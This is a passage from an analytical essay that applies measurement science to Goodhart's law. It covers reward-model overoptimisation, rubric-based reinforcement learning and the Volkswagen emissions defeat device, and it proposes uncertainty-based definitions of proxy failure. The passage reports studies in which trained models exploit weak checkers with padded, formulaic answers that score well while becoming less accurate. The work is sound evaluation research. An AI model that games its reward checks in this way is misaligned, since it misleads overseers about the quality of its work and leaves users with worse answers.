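More data therefore justifies only a little more optimisation. They raised $M$ five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, which makes $\sqrt{\log M}$ only 40% larger. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, their tests favoured the square root.

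*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar degradation in methods that train no separate reward model. It also says that the results of Gao and colleagues prove Goodhart's law. That claim is too strong if the law is about what people really want, because no people judged the optimised answers in the experiment. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the damage depends mainly on how accurately the proxy scores answers that are already good.

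Many developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model checks. In one medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models from different companies as their reference, which they call "a stronger reference, not ground truth". At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training checker had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

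They then asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training with the strong checker. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things rather than avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which seems right if users want good answers overall. Still, the same three judges gave opposite verdicts depending on what they were asked to judge, much as the oval rod had a different diameter under each definition.

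They also tried a signal that uses no outside judge. The language model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write that way without being shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. Developers might therefore be able to use the gap to decide when to stop training, but the evidence for this comes from comparing it with the panel.

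### Truth, reference or neither

| Definition or test | What people compare the proxy with | Nearest idea in metrology |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's remark | Another published series, before and after control | Agreement between results |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | The regulator's true goal | Error against a true value |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The true goal | Error against a true value |
| Skalse and colleagues | Any second reward function | Compatibility, without a tolerance |
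| Laidlaw and colleagues | The true reward | Error against a true value |
| Gao and colleagues | The gold model's score | Error against a reference value |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A panel's verdicts | Error against a reference value |

The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary counts a true value as one kind of reference value, and definitions of Goodhart failure can likewise use a reference other than the true objective. A panel's score can replace $G$ in Manheim and Garrabrant's formulas, or the true reward in Laidlaw's definition, and the algebra remains valid. The resulting claim is narrower, because a proxy that has failed by one panel's standard may not have failed by another's. But people can test it, unlike a claim about a $G$ that no one has access to.

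The definitions that don't specify a reference, Goodhart's and Skalse's, don't need a true objective either. We can use them to tell that two measures have diverged, but not which measure's decline we should regret.

### When the reference is wrong

An experiment that substitutes a gold model for the truth can't reveal the gold model's own faults. Gao and colleagues print some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, the winning answer is "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 30{,}000$, the winning answer is a sentence about potholes, which is wrong but has a gold score of 0.55. A reader can see that the gold model ranked these answers incorrectly only by knowing the answer to the riddle. A single riddle proves little, and Gao and colleagues warn that individual questions don't follow the average trend.

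Such faults can bias the results as well as add noise. The proxy is trained on the gold model's choices, so if the gold model scores long answers too highly, the proxy probably will too. Optimisation then produces long answers and both scores rise, so the experiment appears to succeed, though human readers might disagree.

A metrologist could reply that every calibration has this limit, so it is no more a reason to give up gold models than to give up calibration. The machinist, for example, trusted a certified bar, and measuring it again would not have exposed a mistake in its certificate.

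The reply is partly right, but the machinist's bar came with a stated uncertainty and a documented chain of comparisons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually intend. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this caveat also applies when anyone extends the result to deployed systems. Mahmoud and colleagues come closer to providing a calibration certificate. They checked their panel members against human experts and found agreement of about 80 on a 100-point scale, similar to the agreement between human graders. They don't rule out that the panel and the training checkers share some faults.

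How much the gap matters depends on the conclusion drawn from Gao's experiment. If the gold score is treated as a value fixed by convention, the proxy's error against it is known exactly. The experiment shows that a model trained on tens of thousands of a judge's choices can diverge from that judge when someone optimises against the model, even if the judge's preferences are absurd. Concluding that people would have disliked the optimised answers means using the gold model as an instrument for measuring human preferences, and somebody still has to calibrate it.

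A gold model can be calibrated by comparing it with independent judges, as laboratories do with their standards. If two standards for the metre disagree, at least one of them is faulty. When human readers and a gold model disagree about an answer, one of them may have made a mistake, as with the sponge, or they may be judging different things, like Mahmoud's panel with and without its rubric. If they are judging different things, making either judge more accurate would not make them agree.

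## Can Goodhart failure be defined as disagreement beyond stated uncertainty?

Two laboratories that disagree about a length can work out whether their uncertainties explain the difference. If evaluators of AI systems did the same, they could define Goodhart failure without a true objective. They would need one version of the definition for evaluators trying to judge the same thing and another for evaluators judging different things.

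Parts of such a definition already exist. Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* grades a system's answers every 20 training steps with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another company. It treats divergence between the two scores over time as a sign of hacking, but does not interpret the size of the gap, because a judge that is always too generous would produce a gap without any hacking. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than of the system that exploits it, but still measures it as a distance from true quality. Nobody seems to have added stated uncertainties to a definition of this kind. The definitions below do so by combining these ideas with the laboratories' compatibility test, though the combination is untried.

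### Two evaluators with uncertainties

Let W be a weaker evaluator that serves as the proxy, and S a stronger one that plays no part in training. Each gives an average score, $w$ or $s$, with a standard uncertainty, and $u_d$ is the standard uncertainty of the difference. A Goodhart failure relative to S has occurred if

1. on outputs that nobody selected by W's scores, $w$ and $s$ differ by no more than $k\,u_d$;
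2. on outputs selected by W's scores, $w$ exceeds $s$ by more than $k\,u_d$;
3. $s$ has stopped rising.

The comparison on unselected outputs is needed because, without it, an evaluator that had always scored too high would count as having failed. The condition on $s$ keeps an evaluator from counting as failed merely because it exaggerates a real improvement. If training raises W's score by 3 points and S's by 1, W's score overstates the improvement, but the training is still working by S's standard.

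Suppose W gives a system's ordinary answers 8.6 out of 10 with a standard uncertainty of 0.3, and S gives them 7.9 with a standard uncertainty of 0.4. If the errors are independent,

$$u_d=\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5,$$

and the limit for $k=2$ is 1.0. The scores differ by 0.7, so they are compatible. The developers then train the system to raise W's score, and afterwards W gives 9.8 and S gives 7.2. With the same uncertainties the limit is still 1.0, and the gap is now 2.6. S's score has not risen, so this is a failure.

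The two scores do not establish that the answers have become worse by S's standard. S's score fell by 0.7, but if its errors before and after training are independent, the standard uncertainty of that change is 0.57. At $k=2$, the scores are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.4. Scores from a series of checkpoints give better evidence than two scores. In Yang and colleagues' run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

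A system whose score has stopped rising may still be better than it was before training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their medical runs on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations. The system trained with the weak checker did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Laidlaw's definition requires the optimised system to be worse than a reference policy, so this run would not count as hacking if HealthBench stands in for true reward and the untrained system is the reference. The run would meet the third condition, which seems right, since the last 250 steps made the system worse.

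Frequent checking also causes false alarms. If W and S agree on average, chance alone puts $w$ too far above $s$ about 2.3% of the time at $k=2$. Over 30 independent checkpoints, the probability of at least one such alarm is about a half. With $k=3$, that probability falls to about 4%. The developers could also require the gap to last for several checkpoints.

### When the evaluators share errors

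Two AI judges may well have learned from much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the covariance of the errors in $w$ and $s$ is 0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83. Then

$$u_d=\sqrt{0.09+0.16-2(0.10)}\approx 0.22,$$

and the limit falls from 1.0 to 0.45. The optimised answers fail by an even wider margin. But the ordinary answers now fail too, because their gap of 0.7 is larger than 0.45. W and S disagreed from the start, so by the first condition there has been no Goodhart failure. That is an awkward result, because the gap has nearly quadrupled and nothing about the answers has changed.

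A better rule is to test how much the gap has *grown*. If $d_0$ is the gap on ordinary outputs and $d_1$ the gap on selected ones, replace the first two conditions with

$$d_1-d_0>k\,u(d_1-d_0).$$

Here the gap has grown by 1.9. If errors before training are independent of errors afterwards, the limit is 1.4 without the covariance and 0.63 with it, so the growth exceeds the limit either way. A constant difference in scoring generosity cancels when the earlier gap is subtracted from the later one. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they point out that a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

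Real evaluators do disagree before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their weak checker with the majority vote of their panel on the untrained model's answers. On science questions, the checker credited 19.8% of the criteria when the panel did not, and the panel credited 4.4% when the checker did not, so the checker passed about 15 percentage points more criteria than the panel. On medical questions, the gap was only 3.5 points. The original first condition would probably have excluded the science run, even though the share of newly credited criteria that every panel member rejected rose from 63% to 75% during that run.

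Neither rule detects an error that W and S share, such as a bias toward long answers. If padding raises W's score from 8.6 to 9.8 and S's from 7.9 to 9.1, the gap is still 0.7 and the test misses the error. Allowing for the covariance makes the test more sensitive only to errors that the judges don't share.

It is also easy to estimate the wrong covariance. If both judges score the same 200 answers and the questions happen to be easy, both averages come out high, and repeating the test with new questions will show how large this effect is. But a shared bias toward longer answers is present in every draw, so it adds nothing to the scatter, just as the bar's thermal expansion added nothing to the scatter of the machinist's readings. Detecting it requires a direct test, such as adding empty sentences to some of the answers and checking whether both judges' scores go up.

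### A set of admissible objectives

All of this assumes that W and S are judging the same thing. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check. It separates the loose idea people start from (the "background concept") from an explicit definition of it (the "systematized concept"), and that definition from the instruments that apply it. If two instruments apply the same definition but give different results, the fault lies in how they were built or used. If they apply different definitions, the fault may lie in the definitions, the instruments or both.

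Mathematical reasoning is one of their examples. The MATH benchmark starts from problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A system could get better at one and worse at the other without either benchmark being faulty.

We can use the idea of definitional uncertainty to define failure in such cases. A vague goal has a set of admissible objectives, just as the rod had a set of diameters that all fitted the customer's request. Optimisation has *definitely* failed if the optimised output scores lower than the original on every objective in the set. If it scores higher on some and lower on others, whether optimisation has failed is indeterminate.

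Suppose a ministry pays schools according to their pupils' marks. The ministry could mean any of three things by "understanding mathematics", and it gives pupils a separate test of each that no teacher has prepared them for. The figures are invented.

| Possible objective | Before | After drilling old papers | After drilling arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, accurate calculation | 60 | 57 | 68 |
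| Following a proof | 40 | 33 | 35 |
| Solving everyday problems | 50 | 44 | 49 |
| *Marks in the yearly test (proxy)* | 55 | 70 | 66 |
| Verdict | | Definite failure | Indeterminate |

Drilling old papers lowers all three scores, so it has failed whichever of them the ministry means. It has also failed for anyone who wants a mixture of the three, as long as they never prefer a lower score on one when the other two are equal.

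Drilling arithmetic raises the calculation score and lowers the proof score. More testing won't settle whether the drilling was a failure, because both effects are already clear and the ministry still has to say what it wants.

Each comparison still needs an uncertainty. If every score in the table has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.5, a change must exceed 1.4 to count at $k=2$. The fall from 50 to 49 in everyday problems is too small, so the result for that objective is still inconclusive. More testing could help in this case.

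Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-checker medical run is a real case where the choice of set matters. Their panel rated answers on seven-point scales without seeing the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. If completeness alone is an admissible objective, the verdict is indeterminate. Now suppose an objective gives completeness a weight of $c$ and divides the rest equally among the other three, which fell by 1.62 on average. The optimised answers are worse whenever

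$$1.07c<1.62(1-c),$$

that is, whenever $c$ is below about 60%. Few patients would put that much weight on completeness, so for most reasonable sets this was a definite failure.

### Earlier proposals with many objectives

Charlie Steiner, a researcher on how AI systems might learn human values, argues for doing without a single objective in *Goodhart: Endgame*. Steiner denies that people have one set of "True Values" that a proxy could fail to match. Someone who infers a person's preferences from behaviour has to choose a model of that person, and several models may fit equally well. The usual arguments for Goodhart's law then show how different sets of inferred values come to disagree under optimisation. The set-based definition takes this idea from Steiner and adds the two verdicts.

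Steiner would probably find "indeterminate" too mild a word for some cases. He thinks that when optimisation pushes the world into strange states where all the models of our preferences disagree, the notion of a preference is itself breaking down, and that this is bad. He therefore wants AI systems to be cautious about entering such states. One reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent things. This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement as a warning. The ministry's disagreement about arithmetic is ordinary, and nobody needs to avoid it.

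Research on inferring rewards from behaviour also works with sets of reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the fact that several reward functions usually fit the data, even when the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is often harmless because the plausible rewards may all lead to the same outcome. VIM3 similarly lets people treat a quantity as having an "essentially unique" true value.

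When the choice among rewards does matter, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. That option may be a reward outside the set. If a rod's diameter is either 10.00 or 10.02 mm and nobody knows which, reporting 10.01 mm is certain to be wrong but limits the error to 0.01 mm.

That approach assumes that one reward in the set is the true target and that nobody knows which. The ministry may have no such target, because its goal may be too vague to pick out a single reward. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but finding out more helps only if there is a true target to discover. Otherwise, someone has to decide what the target should be.

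### Can a large uncertainty excuse any failure?

A developer can avoid the label "failure" by stating a larger uncertainty. The gap of 2.6 is compatible at $k=2$ if $u_d$ is at least 1.3. If S's uncertainty stays at 0.4 and the errors are independent, W's must be at least about 1.24.

But then the developer also can't treat the rise in W's score as evidence of improvement. The score rose by 1.2, and if the errors before and after training are independent, the standard uncertainty of that rise is 1.75. The developer may answer that most of W's error is constant, so the rise is known more precisely than either score. But the constant error then also cancels from the growth of the gap, which again counts as Goodhart failure.

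The developer might instead claim a large uncertainty for S, which is harder to answer because S may really be that uncertain. The remedy is to report the verdict along with the smallest growth the test would have detected. On a ten-point scale, a test that would have detected a growth of 0.6 points is informative, whereas one that could miss a growth of 3 points shows very little.

The set-based version can also be gamed. A ministry that lists "marks in the yearly test" among its admissible objectives can never have a definite failure while marks are rising. Less blatantly, it can keep adding objectives until one of them goes up. Fixing the set before training prevents these additions, but it doesn't keep test marks out of the set. For that, somebody other than the ministry has to have a say in what belongs there. If the definition exists only in a scoring script, only engineers can dispute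 it. Relatedly, Wallach and colleagues argue that an explicit definition, kept separate from the instruments, lets users and other affected people join the debate about what to measure.

### What makes S stronger, and what if S is wrong?

Yang and colleagues' stronger judge is a more capable model that costs about 20 times as much to run. Neither price nor general ability is evidence of accuracy at this task. Mahmoud and colleagues have a better criterion, because they compared their panel members with human experts. But panel members that agree with experts on ordinary answers may not agree with them on answers that training has made unusual.

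S may be a useful check mainly because nobody has optimised against it. If so, a developer who trained against S could use W as the check, and W might detect problems that S missed, even though W is worse at grading ordinary answers. NIST applies the same principle to test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. "Independent" would therefore be a better word than "stronger", though an independent evaluator would still be useless if it graded at random.

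S's error may also change during training. Suppose S deducts 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. If answers grow by 400 useful words, this deduction lowers S's score by 0.8, and the test may wrongly attribute the drop to a fault in W. The argument about fixed biases doesn't cover this case. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's errors change with the system's behaviour. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge over-credited and how the answers had changed, and both pointed to formulaic shortcuts.

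Physicists found mistakes in measurements of $G$ in much the same way, by inspecting the experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues went through 53,447 cases in which the training checker credited a criterion and all three panel members rejected it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the checker gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something too loosely related. A person could confirm these faults by reading the criterion and the answer. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind these categories and was also one of the three judges, so the inspection was not independent. It would be more convincing to have doctors and scientists read a few hundred cases.

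If nobody notices a shared fault or a changing bias in S, the definition gives the wrong result about what people want, which is why it includes the words "relative to S".

### Do AI evaluators state uncertainties at all?

The definitions are of little use without stated uncertainties. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks for language models and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from that review that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and come from leading conferences, so the figure leaves out more recent work and many benchmarks released by companies.

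Computer scientists have had a suitable framework since at least 2019, when *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach) brought measurement models from the social sciences into the study of fairness in computing. Its simplest example is a person's height. The paper treats each reading as the "true" height (the quotation marks are in the original) plus an error. If the ruler is unbiased, the errors average out. Errors in the heights people report on dating websites don't, because both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more.

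Stated uncertainty usually leaves out doubt about whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. For example, many American school districts have used a statistical model that estimates teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test scores. The model has an error term for the scores, so it can produce an uncertainty. But that uncertainty is calculated on the assumption that test scores capture effectiveness, which is the assumption most likely to fail if teachers start teaching to the test. Jacobs and Wallach want people to state such assumptions and test them. They also treat fairness as a contested idea, and argue that disputes over its mathematical definition are really disputes about values. In the terms used here, those disputes are about which objectives are admissible, so no compatibility test could settle them.

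*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same tradition to AI judges and treats random error as a reliability problem and systematic error as a validity problem.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right. It scores exactly 50% on those questions every time. As an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population, 50% has a standard uncertainty of about 5 percentage points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

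Many evaluators calculate the 5 points without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST points out that the 5 points overstate the uncertainty for the fixed benchmark, and that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. The same could be true of a gap between W and S, so a training run might have failed on the developers' own questions without giving good evidence that it would fail on other people's.

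The report's method also divides up the variance, much as the machinist's table does. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Their answers to a repeated question were less consistent on the arguments, while their results varied more between questions on the tables. More repetitions would therefore be relatively more useful for the arguments, and more questions for the tables.

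NIST's other work is less developed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, and one of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation, lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the methods still under development. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

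Metrologists have also begun to take an interest in AI. The working group on the GUM held a workshop on AI during its November 2025 meeting, with a round table and four talks by experts from national metrology institutes. According to JCGM, the purpose was to help the group see what it could contribute. The participants concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology, that metrological principles are useful for assuring the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things. BIPM reports that a task group of a BIPM forum on digitalisation plans to prepare guidance on traceability, uncertainty and bias for AI algorithms, in consultation with the JCGM.

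The existing guides help least with classification. A checker that marks a criterion "met" or "not met" is assigning a class rather than measuring a quantity, and *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) finds that the VIM and the GUM hardly cover properties of this kind. The draft fourth edition of the VIM covers them more fully, but it refers readers to a vocabulary written for clinical laboratories for the definition of "examination uncertainty". It does so because the two working groups never agreed on "measurement uncertainty".

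Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by counting the criteria an answer meets, since the share met *is* a quantity. But scoring more answers may not reduce its uncertainty much. Yang and colleagues note that many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". If a checker accepts any answer that opens with a bulleted summary, it makes the same mistake on every prompt, and averaging over more prompts won't remove it.

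Even careful studies leave out some of the uncertainty that the definitions require. Mahmoud and colleagues give intervals that show how much their results depend on the choice of test prompts. But they could do only one training run in each configuration, so nobody knows how much W's and S's scores would have changed with a different random seed.

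## What changes when people or systems optimise for the measurement?

Measuring can change even a lifeless object. A micrometer slightly compresses whatever it grips, but the compression doesn't depend on what reading anyone hopes for, and an experimenter can calculate it and correct for it. Teachers whose school earns money from its pupils' marks also respond to measurement, but they gain from high marks and can change what they teach to get them. A laboratory's statement of uncertainty doesn't account for this kind of response.

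### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, so regulators limit how much NOx a new car may emit per kilometre. In the traditional laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, and instruments analyse the exhaust.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on ordinary American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three cars. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers drove the cars over five Californian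 routes with portable instruments aboard, and the state regulator's laboratory tested the two Volkswagens on rollers. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | On rollers (multiples of the limit) | On the road (multiples of the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | | 1 or less, but about 10 in hilly country |

The first Volkswagen emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre on the laboratory rollers and roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, but the difference in accuracy is far too small to explain this gap. Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, put the extra uncertainty of later instruments at 14 to 17% for a car that emits 0.5 grams per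 kilometre. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones, so if anything the comparison favoured the cars.

The explanation became public on 18 September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesels with such software in the United States. The software's inputs included barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. EPA wrote in the notice, as quoted by Scientific American, that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

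Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the problem. Three runs of the second Volkswagen had a standard deviation of only 0.002 grams per kilometre, because the software did the same thing each time. Repeated readings also failed to reveal the thermal expansion of the machinist's bar, but a thermometer was enough to detect it. The more closely a second laboratory followed the official procedure, the more certain it was to get the same misleading result from these cars.

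### A quantity defined by its own test

Some quantities are defined only by the procedure for measuring them. A metal's Rockwell hardness, for instance, is a number calculated from how deep a standard point sinks into the metal under a standard load. Similarly, a car's official emissions are the grams per kilometre it emits on a particular driving cycle under stated conditions.

By that definition, the laboratory's result of 0.022 grams was correct. The instruments worked, the driver followed the cycle, and the car emitted about that much during the test. The measurement error $x-\tau$ was close to zero, yet the result did not indicate what the car emitted on the road. Goodhart failure therefore doesn't have to be a measurement error, and even a flawless uncertainty calculation for the laboratory result would not have revealed it.

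By Bridgman's doctrine, road tests and laboratory tests define different quantities, so their results can't contradict each other. A manufacturer can use this as a defence. West Virginia University later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels. In a statement that Automotive Testing Technology International published, the company questioned which of the road results were comparable with results from the EPA's laboratory procedures.

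Laboratory and on-road emissions are different quantities, but the laboratory figure was meant to reflect real driving. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) recalls that European legislation required the Commission to keep its tests under review so that they did so adequately. The Commission found that they didn't, especially for NOx from diesels. European and American law also banned "defeat devices", which the EPA defines as devices that bypass or disable a required part of the emission controls. To show that Volkswagen had used one, the EPA had to establish what the software did, and nobody had to state the car's true emissions.

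A car probably has no single true emission value for the road. The first Volkswagen's NOx more than doubled from the cleanest route to the dirtiest, and the second emitted less than the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. "Emissions in real driving" is as incomplete a description as "the diameter" of the oval rod. This didn't affect the verdict on the two Volkswagens, because the results for all five routes were far above the limit. But the BMW met the limit on most routes and exceeded it about tenfold in the hills, so whether it failed depends on how much hill driving counts, which a more accurate instrument can't settle.

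### Gaps that grow

The gap between official and real emissions can also grow without software like Volkswagen's, which was an extreme case. European regulators measure carbon dioxide on a driving cycle too. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that cars newly registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that by 2016 the gap had reached about 37%. If the test had merely been unrepresentative, the percentage gap would probably have stayed fairly steady. Such a large increase suggests that manufacturers were tuning their cars to the cycle, although heavier traffic or more use of air conditioning may explain part of it.

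The EU began to replace the cycle in 2017, and the gap shrank. The European Environment Agency says the new test is designed to represent real driving and to give comparable results across vehicles. These aims conflict to some extent. Results are comparable because every car follows the same schedule, which also means manufacturers know exactly what to optimise for.

Since 2021 new cars have had to record their fuel use. These records show a gap between official and real fuel use of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Fuel logs that drivers enter on a German website show a gap of only 11 to 12% for the same years, but the gap is growing again in both sources. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with combustion engines fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that the cars' real emissions fell by 1%.

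In 2023, plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official CO2 value, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on the battery more than they do. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on the battery. If the test assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 22.5 grams. If owners drive only 25% of the distance on the battery, the real figure is 112.5 grams. Every measurement behind the official figure can be accurate, because the error is in the assumed share of electric driving, a weight written into the figure's definition. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) revises these weights in two steps, the second using data recorded by the cars.

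A measure can still work even as the gap grows. The European limit for NOx from diesels fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 3 standard to 80 under Euro 6. Giechaskiel and colleagues say that road emissions were about twice the laboratory figure for Euro 3 cars, while the first Euro 6 cars typically emitted 3 to 7 times the limit on the road. If the Euro 3 cars only just met their limit in the laboratory, road emissions fell from about 1,000 milligrams per kilometre to between 240 and 560, a proportionally smaller improvement than the official figures showed.

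### An allowance for the instruments

In September 2017 the EU added a road test. Portable instruments are less accurate than those in a laboratory, so the EU had to decide how far above 80 milligrams a result could be before a car failed. At first the Commission allowed 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams. It explained in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) that this was to let manufacturers adapt gradually. After that, results could exceed the limit only by a margin for the extra uncertainty of the portable instruments.

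Giechaskiel and colleagues describe how the Commission's research centre estimated that margin in 2017. In a calculation like the machinist's table, the researchers added the relative uncertainties of the exhaust flow, the NOx concentration and the distance in quadrature. After they allowed for the timing of the signals and subtracted the laboratory's own uncertainty, about 12% remained, or 10 milligrams at the limit. They then added the effect of drift in the gas analyser's zero point, which contributes up to 10 milligrams if it builds up steadily during the trip and can contribute 25 if it is there from the start. The total came to between 24 and 43% of the limit.

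The margin leaves out the effects of route and driving style, which regulators handled separately with rules about which trips count as valid. In metrological terms, they kept instrumental uncertainty apart from definitional uncertainty and reduced the second by defining the quantity in more detail. Neither step requires a true emission value, because the margin is relative to laboratory equipment and the rules are a convention.

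According to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the regulations, the permitted multiple later fell to 1.43 and then to 1.10, which is 88 milligrams. ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) gives the same two figures and a smaller cut, from 1.5 to 1.34, for the number of soot particles. A 2021 review by the research centre had supported a margin of 0.23 for NOx, more than twice what the regulators adopted, though they also changed how testers calculate the result. DieselNet credits the road test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls.

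A road test with predictable rules can also become a target. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) sets the next standard, Euro 7. It says road tests should reflect normal driving and exclude "biased driving", and it prohibits strategies that make a non-compliant vehicle appear compliant.

### The best of a thousand

Optimisation can spoil a stated uncertainty even if nobody cheats and nothing adapts. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's value plus an error,

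$$S = V + E,$$

where $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Someone who doesn't believe in true values can read $V$ as the score that a careful panel would give.)

The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages $3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winning answer's value and error therefore average 2.3 each.

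For an answer that nobody selected, the interval $S\pm2$ contains the value about 95% of the time, since it misses only if the error exceeds 2 in either direction. Given an answer's score $s$, its error is normally distributed with a mean of $s/2$ and a variance of 1/2. Allowing for variation in the winning score, the winner's error has a mean of 2.29 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so it exceeds 2, and the interval misses the value, about 65% of the time.

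| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | Average error in it | How often $S\pm2$ misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 84% |

The developer's uncertainty was correct for the batch as a whole. About 45 of the 1,000 intervals miss the true value, as expected, and in about 23 of those the score is too high. Choosing the highest score makes it likely that the winner is one of the 23.

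The same effect occurs when someone picks the steel bar that measures longest. If the factory's bars vary in length with a standard deviation of 5 micrometres, and the instrument's errors are equally large, the longest reading from 1,000 bars will be about 23 micrometres above average, and about half of that will be error. Laboratories seldom face this problem because a customer normally brings them a particular bar to measure.

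Selection still works in this example. The winning answer is worth 2.3 more than an average one, and the winner improves as the number of answers to choose from grows. The score exceeds the value by more than the stated uncertainty, but the value is still rising, so this alone would not meet the definition of Goodhart failure proposed earlier.

### A prior that allows for selection

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) analyses this effect for people who estimate the worth of several options and choose the one that looks best. If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A person who trusts it should expect disappointment, even though each estimate is unbiased.

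Their remedy is Bayesian. The developer should combine each score with what they knew beforehand about how values vary. In the example, the value of an answer with score $s$ is then normally distributed with mean $s/2$ and variance 1/2, which gives the interval

$$\frac{s}{2}\pm1.41.$$

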